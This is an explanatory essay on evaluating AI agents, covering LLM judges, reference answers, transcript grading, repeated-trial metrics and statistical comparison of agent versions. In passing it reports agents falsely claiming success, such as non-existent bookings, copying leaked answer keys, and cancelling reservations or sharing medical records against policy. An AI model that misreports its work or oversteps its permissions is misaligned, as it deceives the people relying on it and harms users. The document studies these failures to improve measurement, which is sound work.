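Suppose an agent is asked what year a bridge builder went bankrupt. It finds no record, reasons that many firms failed in the Depression, and guesses "1931", which matches the reference. A judge that sees only the answer and the reference passes it. This verdict is correct under the definition of true accuracy, and it misleads only if someone takes it as evidence that the agent can research bankruptcies. The transcript would show that no source supported the date. Running the question again can also reveal a lucky guess, because the agent will often get it wrong on another try.

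An agent with web access may instead find a page that contains the test's answer key and copy "1931" from it. The judge passes this answer as well, and repeating the trial may not help, because the agent can find the same page every time. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this problem. Search results may reveal only the test's name or a question's identifier, give context that narrows the search, or contain both the question and its answer. A developer can use code to search the transcripts for pages that contain the question's wording, since searching for "1931" alone would also flag every legitimate source of the answer.

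Sound work can also end in a wrong answer. If an agent identifies the right firm, finds a newspaper report from March 1931 and then types "1913", the judge marks the answer wrong, as it should. But the agent gets the same grade as one that never found the firm, although the two agents need very different fixes.

An answer-only judge is least suitable when an agent reports a booking that doesn't exist. If the reference says that the flight is booked, the judge passes the report. The transcript may show that the booking tool returned an error, but only the database shows whether the booking exists. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false claims of success made up 45 to 48% of agents' failures in some customer-service settings, but only 3% in another. Model judges were poor at detecting these claims. On the customer-service tasks, no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, while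 a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges seemed to rely on confident closing language.

### Transcript judges without a reference

Those tasks come from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and uses tools to read and change a database. The test's built-in scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference for each task. A company that serves real customers has no such reference, so it may have a judge read the transcripts instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether the two methods give the same results.

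Two agent models each attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks three times under each of four levels of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 trials. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript twice, including the tool calls. It had no reference answer or end state, so the results do not show how well a judge grades answers against references.

The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the built-in scoring on only 56.2% of trials. Both figures are largely due to its leniency. It passed 2,065 of the 2,160 trials, while the built-in scoring passed 1,153. A judge that passed every trial would always have repeated its verdict and would have agreed with the built-in scoring on 53.4% of trials.

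To find out which method was right, two people labelled 120 of the trials without seeing any grader's verdict. In 11 of these, the agent had made a database change it should not have made. In one typical failure, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and it did so even though the policy didn't allow it. The judge passed all 11 when it was given shortened transcripts, and 10 when Im gave it the full ones.

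The published error rates imply the following sensitivity and specificity for whether the agent handled the request correctly:

| Grader | Information it had | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | Reference end state and actions | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0 of 11 |
| Simple rule | Whether the database should change, and whether it did | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0 of 11 |
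| GPT-4.1 mini | Transcript | 0.97 | 0.08 | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Transcript and policy | 1.00 | 0.13 | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcript | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcript and policy | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0 of 11 |

GPT-4.1 mini did barely better than chance here, with a Youden's J of about 0.04. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.46, about the same as the simple rule. When Sol also had the policy, it caught every forbidden change but marked 40 of the 55 trials that people had found fully correct as failures. Giving a judge more information can make it stricter without making it more accurate.

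The simple rule's perfect record on forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task's reference called for no change, which is exactly what the rule checks. The rule missed 25 trials in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. There were also only 11 cases of forbidden changes, and Im was one of the two labellers. But the main finding, that a transcript judge can be highly consistent and still miss most failures, doesn't depend on those cases.

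### What the judge sees and what it is asked

A transcript judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct trials, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. Qwen 2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters, judged each trial from only the customer's request and the reply. It flagged between 34 and 76% of the trials with each of these four faults, but it flagged the matching correct trials just as often because its input was identical. A developer who measured only the share of faults caught would have wrongly concluded that the judge could detect them.

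The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct trials when it received the whole transcript and an instruction to check each step. It missed many of the faults when it received every step but was instructed to judge only the reply.

The step-checking judge still didn't reliably check the final message. In some trials, Mohammadi had added one of four invented sentences to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge caught one of these sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 trials. It also did worse on agents' own mistakes than on inserted faults, flagging 6 of 13 faulty trials, probably because the inserted faults were easier to notice. A developer who adds a transcript judge should therefore still compare the final answer with the reference separately.

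### AgentJudgeBench

A judge can also have a reference for the steps themselves. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) has 3,808 office tasks, each with a reference sequence of two to five tool calls and an easy, a medium and a hard version of the request. Five models planned the calls, but the calls were never run, so the benchmark tests judging of plans, not end states.

A program compared each plan with the reference on four aspects: choice of tools, names of the inputs, order, and coverage of the request. Six judges graded the same aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the reference and once without. If the program's score is $p$ and the judge's is $v$, their alignment is

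$$1 - |p - v|$$

averaged over all plans and aspects. Alignment fell as the requests became harder, about 1.5 times as fast without the reference. On hard requests without the reference, the six judges scored almost the same, which Verma and colleagues interpret as a ceiling that more capable judges can't overcome.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation. A judge that gives full marks to everything has $v = 1$, so its alignment equals $p$, the planning model's own score. For plans by Llama 3.3 70B, this gives:

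| Version of the request | Full marks for every plan | Six judges without the reference | Six judges with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.1% | 94.5–95.7% | 89.0–96.6% |
| Medium | 92.5% | 90.7–92.2% | 86.5–93.6% |
| Hard | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |

Without the reference, the judges did no better than a rule that passes everything, and their prompt told them to give full marks by default. Their alignment fell on hard requests largely because the plans got worse. However, they beat the rule by about 4 to 8 points on hard requests when the plans came from the weakest model, so their grades carried some information.

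With the reference, the best judge beat the rule by 3 points on hard requests, but two leading models became less aligned on average, GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. Verma and colleagues think these judges rely too heavily on the reference. To test this, they gave Gemini a reference from an unrelated task, and its alignment on medium and hard requests was the same as with the right one. That result is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because a judge that compared plans with an unrelated reference would have failed nearly all of them. Perhaps having any reference at all changed how Gemini graded.

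The researchers also compared the three-grade scale with pass or fail. The open model QwQ-32B had the highest alignment on the three-grade scale, but GPT-OSS-20B had the highest after they merged the grades into pass or fail. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. The researchers conclude that the middle grade contains useful information and recommend keeping it.

Their method of merging grades can't support this conclusion. They changed each 0.5 to a pass if the program's score was at least 0.5 and to a fail if it was lower, so every 0.5 counted as correct. This rewards judges for hedging, since a judge that gave 0.5 to every plan would have achieved perfect alignment. GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5 in 26.5% of its grades and gained 13 points, while QwQ-32B gave it in 15.2% and gained 7. A fair comparison would treat 0.5 the same way for every plan regardless of the program's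 score, as in the earlier comparison of answers about climate reports.

### Outcomes or steps

The case for grading outcomes is that agents find valid routes nobody foresaw. One agent may search three sources and another ten before both reach the same answer. Anthropic found that tests which require particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, and it generally recommends grading what the agent produced.

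In an example from Verma and colleagues, an agent had to decide whether a purchase was unusual by checking its time, checking its amount and combining the two results. The agent checked the amount before the time, unlike the reference. Either order works, but the program gave the plan a third of the marks for order because only the last step was in the same position as in the reference.

A reference end state can also be too narrow. On a flight-booking task in tau2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had expected, but the model failed the test. Conversely, an agent that does nothing can pass if the correct end state is an unchanged database.

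Checking an agent's steps can reveal harm that the outcome doesn't show. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents that help patients obtain care, for example by arranging a new walker. Such an agent must get the patient's consent before it shares medical records, which can't be taken back once shared. Fourteen models made 1,974 attempts at 47 simulated cases. They reached every required outcome in 921 attempts, but in 254 of those (28%) they broke at least one rule, most often by acting without permission. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its attempts, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5% of all its attempts.

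Other studies of customer-service agents found similar gaps. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that about 27% of GPT-5's successes, and more than three quarters of a Mistral model's, violated procedure or the standards for dealing with the user. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 transcripts that had received a perfect score. That figure depends heavily on which rules count. The violations the paper describes include writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the instructions but may harm nobody.

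A developer can check rules without prescribing a route, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. In *BABA-Bench*, software checks each action for permission and evidence, and against a list of prohibited actions, but lets the agent choose its route. It also accepts alternative end states when more than one is valid.

Intermediate checkpoints are another compromise. Anthropic suggests checking whether particular changes have occurred at a few points in a long task, without validating every step. For the bankruptcy question, a person could write references for three checkpoints: the name of the firm, a source that gives the date, and the date itself. An agent that slips only at the end would reach the first two, so the developer would know to look at the last step. It is best to report these results next to the pass rate rather than add them to it, because the user still received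 the wrong year. An agent that finds the date without naming the firm should not lose marks for missing that checkpoint.

Checks on steps can also go wrong, especially if they use an incomplete record. One safeguard that Im tested was a model that reviewed changes before they reached the database. It was given only the first 800 characters of each message. In one trial the order's status came after that point, so the reviewer rejected a legitimate change five times and the agent never made it.

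If an agent only answers questions, the developer usually just needs to add a search of the transcripts for leaked answers. For an agent that can spend money, delete data or share records, the developer also needs to check the end state and whether the agent took any forbidden actions.

### Repeated trials

An agent may pass a question in one trial and fail it in the next. Two measures describe this variation. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each trial succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

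$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With a 75% success rate and three trials, pass@3 is $1 - 0.25^3$, or 98%, and pass^3 is $0.75^3$, or 42%. The same agent can look almost perfect or quite unreliable, depending on the metric. Pass@k is suitable when someone can identify the successful attempt, for example by running tests on code. The user of a question-answering agent usually sees one answer and can't tell whether it is right, so the ordinary success rate matters more, or pass^k if the agent has to be dependable.

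A developer can't calculate either measure from the average over a whole batch, because questions differ in difficulty. All three of these agents have an average success rate of 75%:

| Success rate on individual questions | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on every question | 98% | 42% |
| 100% on half of them, 50% on the other half | 94% | 56% |
| 100% on three quarters of them, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% |

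The last agent gains nothing from another attempt. Anthropic notes that when a capable model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task is usually broken.

Real results show the same effect. In *BABA-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both passed 52.5% of their attempts. If every case had been equally hard, each model would have passed all three attempts on about 14% of the cases. Claude did so on 27.7% and Grok on 38.3%. Grok seems more consistent, but the difference is only 5 cases out of 47.

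To estimate pass^k for a question, a developer should run at least $k$ trials and calculate the share of possible sets of $k$ trials that contain only passes. If 4 of 5 trials pass, there are 10 possible sets of three, and 4 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed pass rate of 80% would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

The judge's errors distort both measures more than they distort the pass rate of a single trial. Suppose the judge in the running example grades three trials and errs independently each time. If the agent is always right, the probability that all three trials pass is only $0.9^3$, or 73%. If the agent is always wrong, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%. The second figure would be lower in practice, because an agent that repeats the same wrong answer will often get the same verdict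 each time, but pass@k still gives the judge several chances to pass a wrong answer. Before relying on pass@k, a developer should have people check the questions on which only one trial passed.

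## What a change in pass rate shows about a new version

Developers usually run a test like this to find out whether a change to the agent helped. Suppose the old version passed 248 of the 400 questions (62%) and a version with a new prompt passes 262 (65.5%). The conclusion that the agent has improved depends on four premises:

1. The questions, the references and the judge stayed the same.
2. The judge makes each kind of error equally often on both versions.
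3. The rise is larger than chance would produce.
4. Nobody chose or tuned the new version for its score on this test.

If all four hold, the true improvement is probably larger than 3.5 points. The judge in the running example has a Youden's J of 0.70, and an agent whose true accuracy rises from 60% to 65% moves only from 62% to 65.5% on its scale. Some of the newly correct answers replace wrong ones that the judge had already passed, and the judge fails some of the new correct ones. In general,

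$$\text{change in pass rate} = J \times \text{change in true accuracy}$$

With a J of 0.3, the same five-point improvement would appear as 1.5 points.

The shrinkage also depends on which mistakes the new version corrects. Suppose half of the old version's wrong answers are obvious and half are subtle, and the judge fails 95% of the obvious ones but only 65% of the subtle ones. The judge's overall specificity is still 0.80. A five-point improvement in accuracy then raises the pass rate by 4.3 points if the new version corrects obvious mistakes, but only 2.8 points if it corrects subtle ones.

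A flat pass rate is weak evidence that nothing improved, especially when the rate is already high. Anthropic notes that when agents have nearly solved a test, only the hardest tasks remain, so large improvements in ability raise the score only slightly.

### Changes to the questions, references or grading

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research mentioned earlier, rose from 42% to 95% in about a week. Anthropic gives only the combined effect of several changes, but the benchmark's maintainers separate them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They had first run the model in CORE-Agent, their own scaffold (the software that lets a model work as an agent). Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and found faults in the grading. The percentages imply these counts:

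| What changed | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent | 42% | 19 of 45 |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 78% | 35 of 45 |
| The same run, after repairs to the grading and tasks | 95% | 42 of 44 |

The first increase was a real improvement in the agent, because its software had changed. The second increase, of about 17 points, happened without any change to the agent.

The grader was code rather than a language model, and it accepted results within a range that the maintainers had calculated from three runs of their own. Where those runs gave identical results, the range was a single value, so the code rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some other tasks were ambiguous. The maintainers read Opus 4.5's answers to the eight affected tasks and marked them all correct. They also dropped one task because its dataset had disappeared from the web.

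The corrected score isn't comparable with the older ones. On the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, only the Opus 4.5 entry has a manually corrected score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in Claude Code under the original grading, so the fair comparison is with Opus 4.5's original 78%, not its corrected 95%.

Keeping the scaffold fixed can also mislead. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 42% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%, so a developer who replaced only the model would have concluded that the new one was worse. With Claude Code as the scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 78% and Opus 4.1 scored 42%. All four scores come from single runs. The nine-point deficit amounts to four tasks and could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 36-point lead.

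### Changes of judge

Replacing the judge can change the pass rate even if the agent's answers stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges from two model families on four datasets. Moving from a Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion clearly improved accuracy. Further increases in size did not reliably improve it, nor did moving between neighbouring MiniMax releases.

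Developers sometimes assume that a newer judge will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having old and new releases of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The judges had a rubric but no reference answers. The results differed for each model:

- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6.** The new release was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation of the scores.
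- **Gemma 3 to 4.** The new release was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a small audit set, which included deliberately clean and flawed proposals. On ordinary proposals the shift was only 0.11, which could be chance.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2.** The new release gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. If a developer had used the scores to select the best 30%, the change of judge would have replaced 59% of the selection.

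The new Mistral judge still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and its lists of defects separated good proposals from bad ones. It failed only when it had to turn its assessment into a number. A reworded prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model could tell good code reviews from bad ones. A judge's general reputation is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with a particular prompt and task.

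Zhang and Yang recommend auditing about 200 judge calls before replacing a judge, then responding according to the result. If the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the developer can convert the old scores to the new scale. If it ranks answers differently, the developer has to regrade the old answers, because no conversion can restore the order. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it. When there are only 400 stored answers, regrading is simplest, since it takes 400 calls and no human work.

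*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for catching unannounced changes to a hosted judge. The current judge regularly regrades a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Because the answers and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about as large as many claimed improvements. The method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs.

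A fixed set of answers can't show whether the judge makes different errors on a new version of the agent, because it contains none of that version's answers.

### Unequal errors on the two versions

Write $A$ for the old version and $B$ for the new one, and let $\theta$ be true accuracy, $p$ the pass rate, Se sensitivity and Sp specificity. The change in the pass rate then has three parts:

$$p_B - p_A = J_A(\theta_B - \theta_A) + \theta_B(\text{Se}_B - \text{Se}_A) - (1-\theta_B)(\text{Sp}_B - \text{Sp}_A)$$

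The first part is the real improvement, reduced by J. The other two arise only because the judge treats the versions differently.

Suppose the new version is right exactly as often as the old one, but it explains its wrong answers more persuasively, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70. With 40% of the answers wrong, the pass rate rises by 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 points, from 62% to 66%. A real five-point improvement in accuracy would raise it by less, 3.5 points.

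A drop in the judge's sensitivity can also hide a real improvement. If the new version improves from 60% to 65% but writes longer answers that are harder for the judge to match with short references, sensitivity might fall from 0.90 to 0.85. That drop would lower the measured pass rate by 3.25 points and hide nearly all of the improvement.

CORE-Bench had this kind of problem. When its maintainers designed the grading, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, and few of the grading's faults showed. Opus 4.5 often used correct methods that the maintainers hadn't anticipated, so the grading code marked more of its correct answers wrong than it had for earlier agents. Anthropic describes a different imbalance in a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some tasks told agents to reach a certain score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the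 instruction scored worse than models that ignored it.

Faults elsewhere in the test can also favour one version. Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested a newer model on data-analysis tasks, and it seemed to beat its predecessor by nine points. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, he was about to report the gain to Anthropic's researchers when he read the transcripts. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the software that ran the test. After he repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

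Arize hosted the conference where Buleandra told this story, so the account is second-hand, and it doesn't give the size of the remaining gain. But it shows why identical conditions aren't enough, since both models ran on the same defective software and the defect harmed one more than the other.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Correcting the pass rates for the judge's errors doesn't solve the problem if the developer measured those errors on only one version. Applying the same error rates to both versions just divides the difference in pass rates by J, which in the running example turns 3.5 points back into 5. If the judge's error rates actually differ between the versions, dividing by J also magnifies the error this causes in the measured difference.

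Fiedler demonstrated this with two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Qwen played the part of the existing model, for which human labels were available, and Gemma that of a challenger without any. The answer key supplied the truth. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
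| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 | −0.24 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 |
| Pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |

Gemma was the better model, but the judge rejected a quarter of its correct answers and almost none of Qwen's, so Gemma's pass rate was 12.7 points lower. Correcting both pass rates with Qwen's error rates divided this difference by 0.38, which increased it to 33 points. The entire 95% interval, from −49 to −19, had the wrong sign. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the difference also had the wrong sign before and after the correction.

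Using separate grader error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference (PPI++), which also used labels from both models, got the sign of the difference right but estimated a lead of 15 points, about three times the true lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with an interval. In biology, that interval lay well below zero, so the developer would have had a warning. In mathematics, the interval included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points when the models were practically equal. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify using the same error rates for both models.

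The judges in this study saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not a reference answer or the model's final answer letter. They had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. Some of the apparent false fails may have been cases where Gemma reached the correct letter through poor reasoning, which a judge following this prompt should reject. A judge that compares short answers with references usually has a much higher J, so errors this large are unlikely.

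Two successive versions of one agent are also more alike than Gemma and Qwen, unless the developer has changed the underlying model. Still, the mechanism applies to any judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, described earlier, found large errors of the same kind in comparisons of coding agents.

Measuring the change in the judge's errors takes many labels. With 40 wrong answers from each version, the difference between the two measured specificities has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the developer would usually miss a fall from 0.80 to 0.70. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 290 wrong answers from each version, and a batch of 400 answers contains only about 160 wrong ones. Using the human labels to estimate the difference in accuracy itself is better.

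### Chance and paired comparison

If each version answered its own random sample of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference in pass rates would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{400} + \frac{0.655 \times 0.345}{400}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

The observed rise of 3.5 points is about one standard error. The pass rates of two equally good versions would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

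Giving both versions the same questions reduces the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares the two designs to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second exam may have been easier. The same gap means more if both sat the same exam. To benefit from this, the developer has to compare the versions question by question:

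| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 225 | 23 | 248 |
| **Old version fails** | 37 | 115 | 152 |
| **Total** | 262 | 138 | 400 |

The 340 questions on which the verdicts agree have no effect on the difference. It comes from the 37 questions that the agent gained and the 23 that it lost. Score each gain as +1, each loss as −1 and every other question as 0. As *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) sets out, the paired standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. Here it is

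$$\frac{\sqrt{37 + 23 - 14^2/400}}{400} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the rise runs from about −0.3 to +7.3 points, so the result suggests an improvement but is also compatible with no change. If the verdicts had differed on 185 questions, about as many as expected for two unrelated agents with these pass rates, pairing the verdicts by question would not have narrowed the interval.

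Part of the remaining noise comes from variation between an agent's trials. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that it is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several trials per question can greatly reduce the noise. The developer can measure the variation between trials by running the old version twice and comparing the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, in which any difference must be due to chance.

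Suppose the verdicts on two runs of the old version differ on 40 questions, and the new version is equally variable. Then about two thirds of the variance in the comparison comes from variation between trials, and five trials per question would remove most of it:

| Design with 400 questions | Standard error of the change in pass rate | True gain it would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|
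| Different questions, one trial each | 3.4 points | 14 points |
| Same questions, one trial each | 1.9 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, five trials each | 1.3 points | 5 points |

The last column allows for the shrinkage by J and assumes that the judge errs equally on both versions. Running five trials per question takes 4,000 agent runs instead of 800. With one trial per question, the developer would need about 950 questions to detect a five-point gain as often as with five trials.

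Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Checking for significance after every new result makes false alarms much more likely. Li repeatedly applied an ordinary 5% test to streams of judge scores in which nothing had changed, and 75% of the streams triggered a false alarm. A developer should therefore fix the number of questions and trials in advance, or use a test designed for continuous monitoring, such as the one Li proposes.

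### Versions chosen for their score

Developers often try several prompts and keep the one with the highest pass rate. Suppose ten versions are equally good, each with a long-run pass rate of 62%. On 400 questions, the standard deviation of a measured pass rate is 2.4 points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will seem to be

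$$1.54 \times 2.4 \approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

better than it is. That is slightly more than the rise from a real five-point improvement.

If all ten versions answer the same questions, their errors aren't independent, since an easy set of questions raises every version's pass rate. The apparent gain is then smaller, about 2.1 points if the verdicts on any two versions differ on 60 questions. In either case, the gain should disappear when the developer tests the winner on new questions.

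Testing on new questions doesn't help if the winner scores higher only because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers. Suppose the ten versions are equally accurate, but the judge's specificity varies between them with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 40% of the answers wrong, this alone makes their pass rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the highest rate would be about 3 points above the average even on an unlimited number of questions, because the judge would keep making the same kinds of mistakes. Only human labels, or perhaps a judge with different weaknesses, would reveal this.

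It isn't clear how often such tuning happens by accident. Zhang and Yang looked for gains specific to one judge over six rounds of revising research proposals and detected no moderate or large ones. No context carried over between rounds, and they don't extend the result to systems where it does. Software that searches through hundreds of prompts also has far more opportunities to find a judge's weaknesses.

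The choice of questions can favour the new version too. Suppose two versions are equally good, and each passes 30 questions that the other fails. If a developer builds a test from the 152 questions that the old version failed, the old version scores 0% and the new one 20%. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which is a good way to check whether particular faults are gone. A fair comparison of two versions needs questions chosen without looking at either version's results.

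### A procedure for comparing versions

A developer can guard against most of these problems in six steps:

1. **Fix the test.** Settle the judge's model, prompt, rubric and pass threshold before the run, along with the number of trials. Arize recommends saving the judge's model, prompt, rubric and output format together as one numbered version, so that nobody can change one of them unnoticed.
2. **Run both versions at about the same time.** Stored answers are a poor baseline for an agent that searches the web, because websites change. CORE-Bench's maintainers note that tasks get harder as more sites add tests to keep out bots.
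3. **Grade both sets of answers together.** Mix the answers and hide which version wrote them, so that an unannounced change to the judge affects both versions alike. If the judge or a reference has changed since an earlier comparison, regrade the stored answers from that comparison too.
4. **Read what changed.** In the running example, this means reading the answers and transcripts for the 60 questions whose verdicts differ. If many of the 37 gains are wrong answers that the judge now passes, the agent hasn't improved as much as the pass rate suggests.
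5. **Label a fresh random sample from both versions.** Reading only the changed verdicts isn't enough, because an answer can get better or worse while its verdict stays the same. People should grade both versions' answers to the same randomly chosen questions.
6. **Confirm the result on unseen questions.** CORE-Bench's maintainers kept back a private set of tasks, based on different papers, until an agent passed 80% of the public ones. A reserved set loses its value if the developer uses it repeatedly to choose between versions.

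The labels in the fifth step are the best protection against a misleading judge, but a small sample can't confirm a small gain. If the two versions differ in correctness on 15% of questions, human labels for 100 questions give a margin of about ±8 points on the difference. That would be enough to detect an error as large as the one in Fiedler's biology test, but not to distinguish a five-point improvement from none. To do that, the developer would need labels for several hundred questions, or a method such as PPI++.

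### When 20 questions are enough

A small test can detect a large improvement. Anthropic began testing its research agent with about 20 questions, because early in development a change to the prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. With the judge in the running example, the measured pass rate would rise from 41% to 76%, or from about 8 passes to 15.

A simple paired test shows where the limit lies. If the two versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Six changes in the same direction would then occur with probability

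$$2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 3\%$$

while five would occur with a probability of about 6%. At the usual 5% level, a developer therefore needs at least six gains and no losses, which is a rise of 30 points on 20 questions. With one loss, at least eight gains are necessary. Since this judge shrinks real improvements by 30%, the true gain would have to be around 43 points.

Twenty questions are enough to show that a major change worked or that an update broke the agent, but not to choose between two good prompts. As an agent matures, improvements get smaller, and the test needs more questions to detect them.
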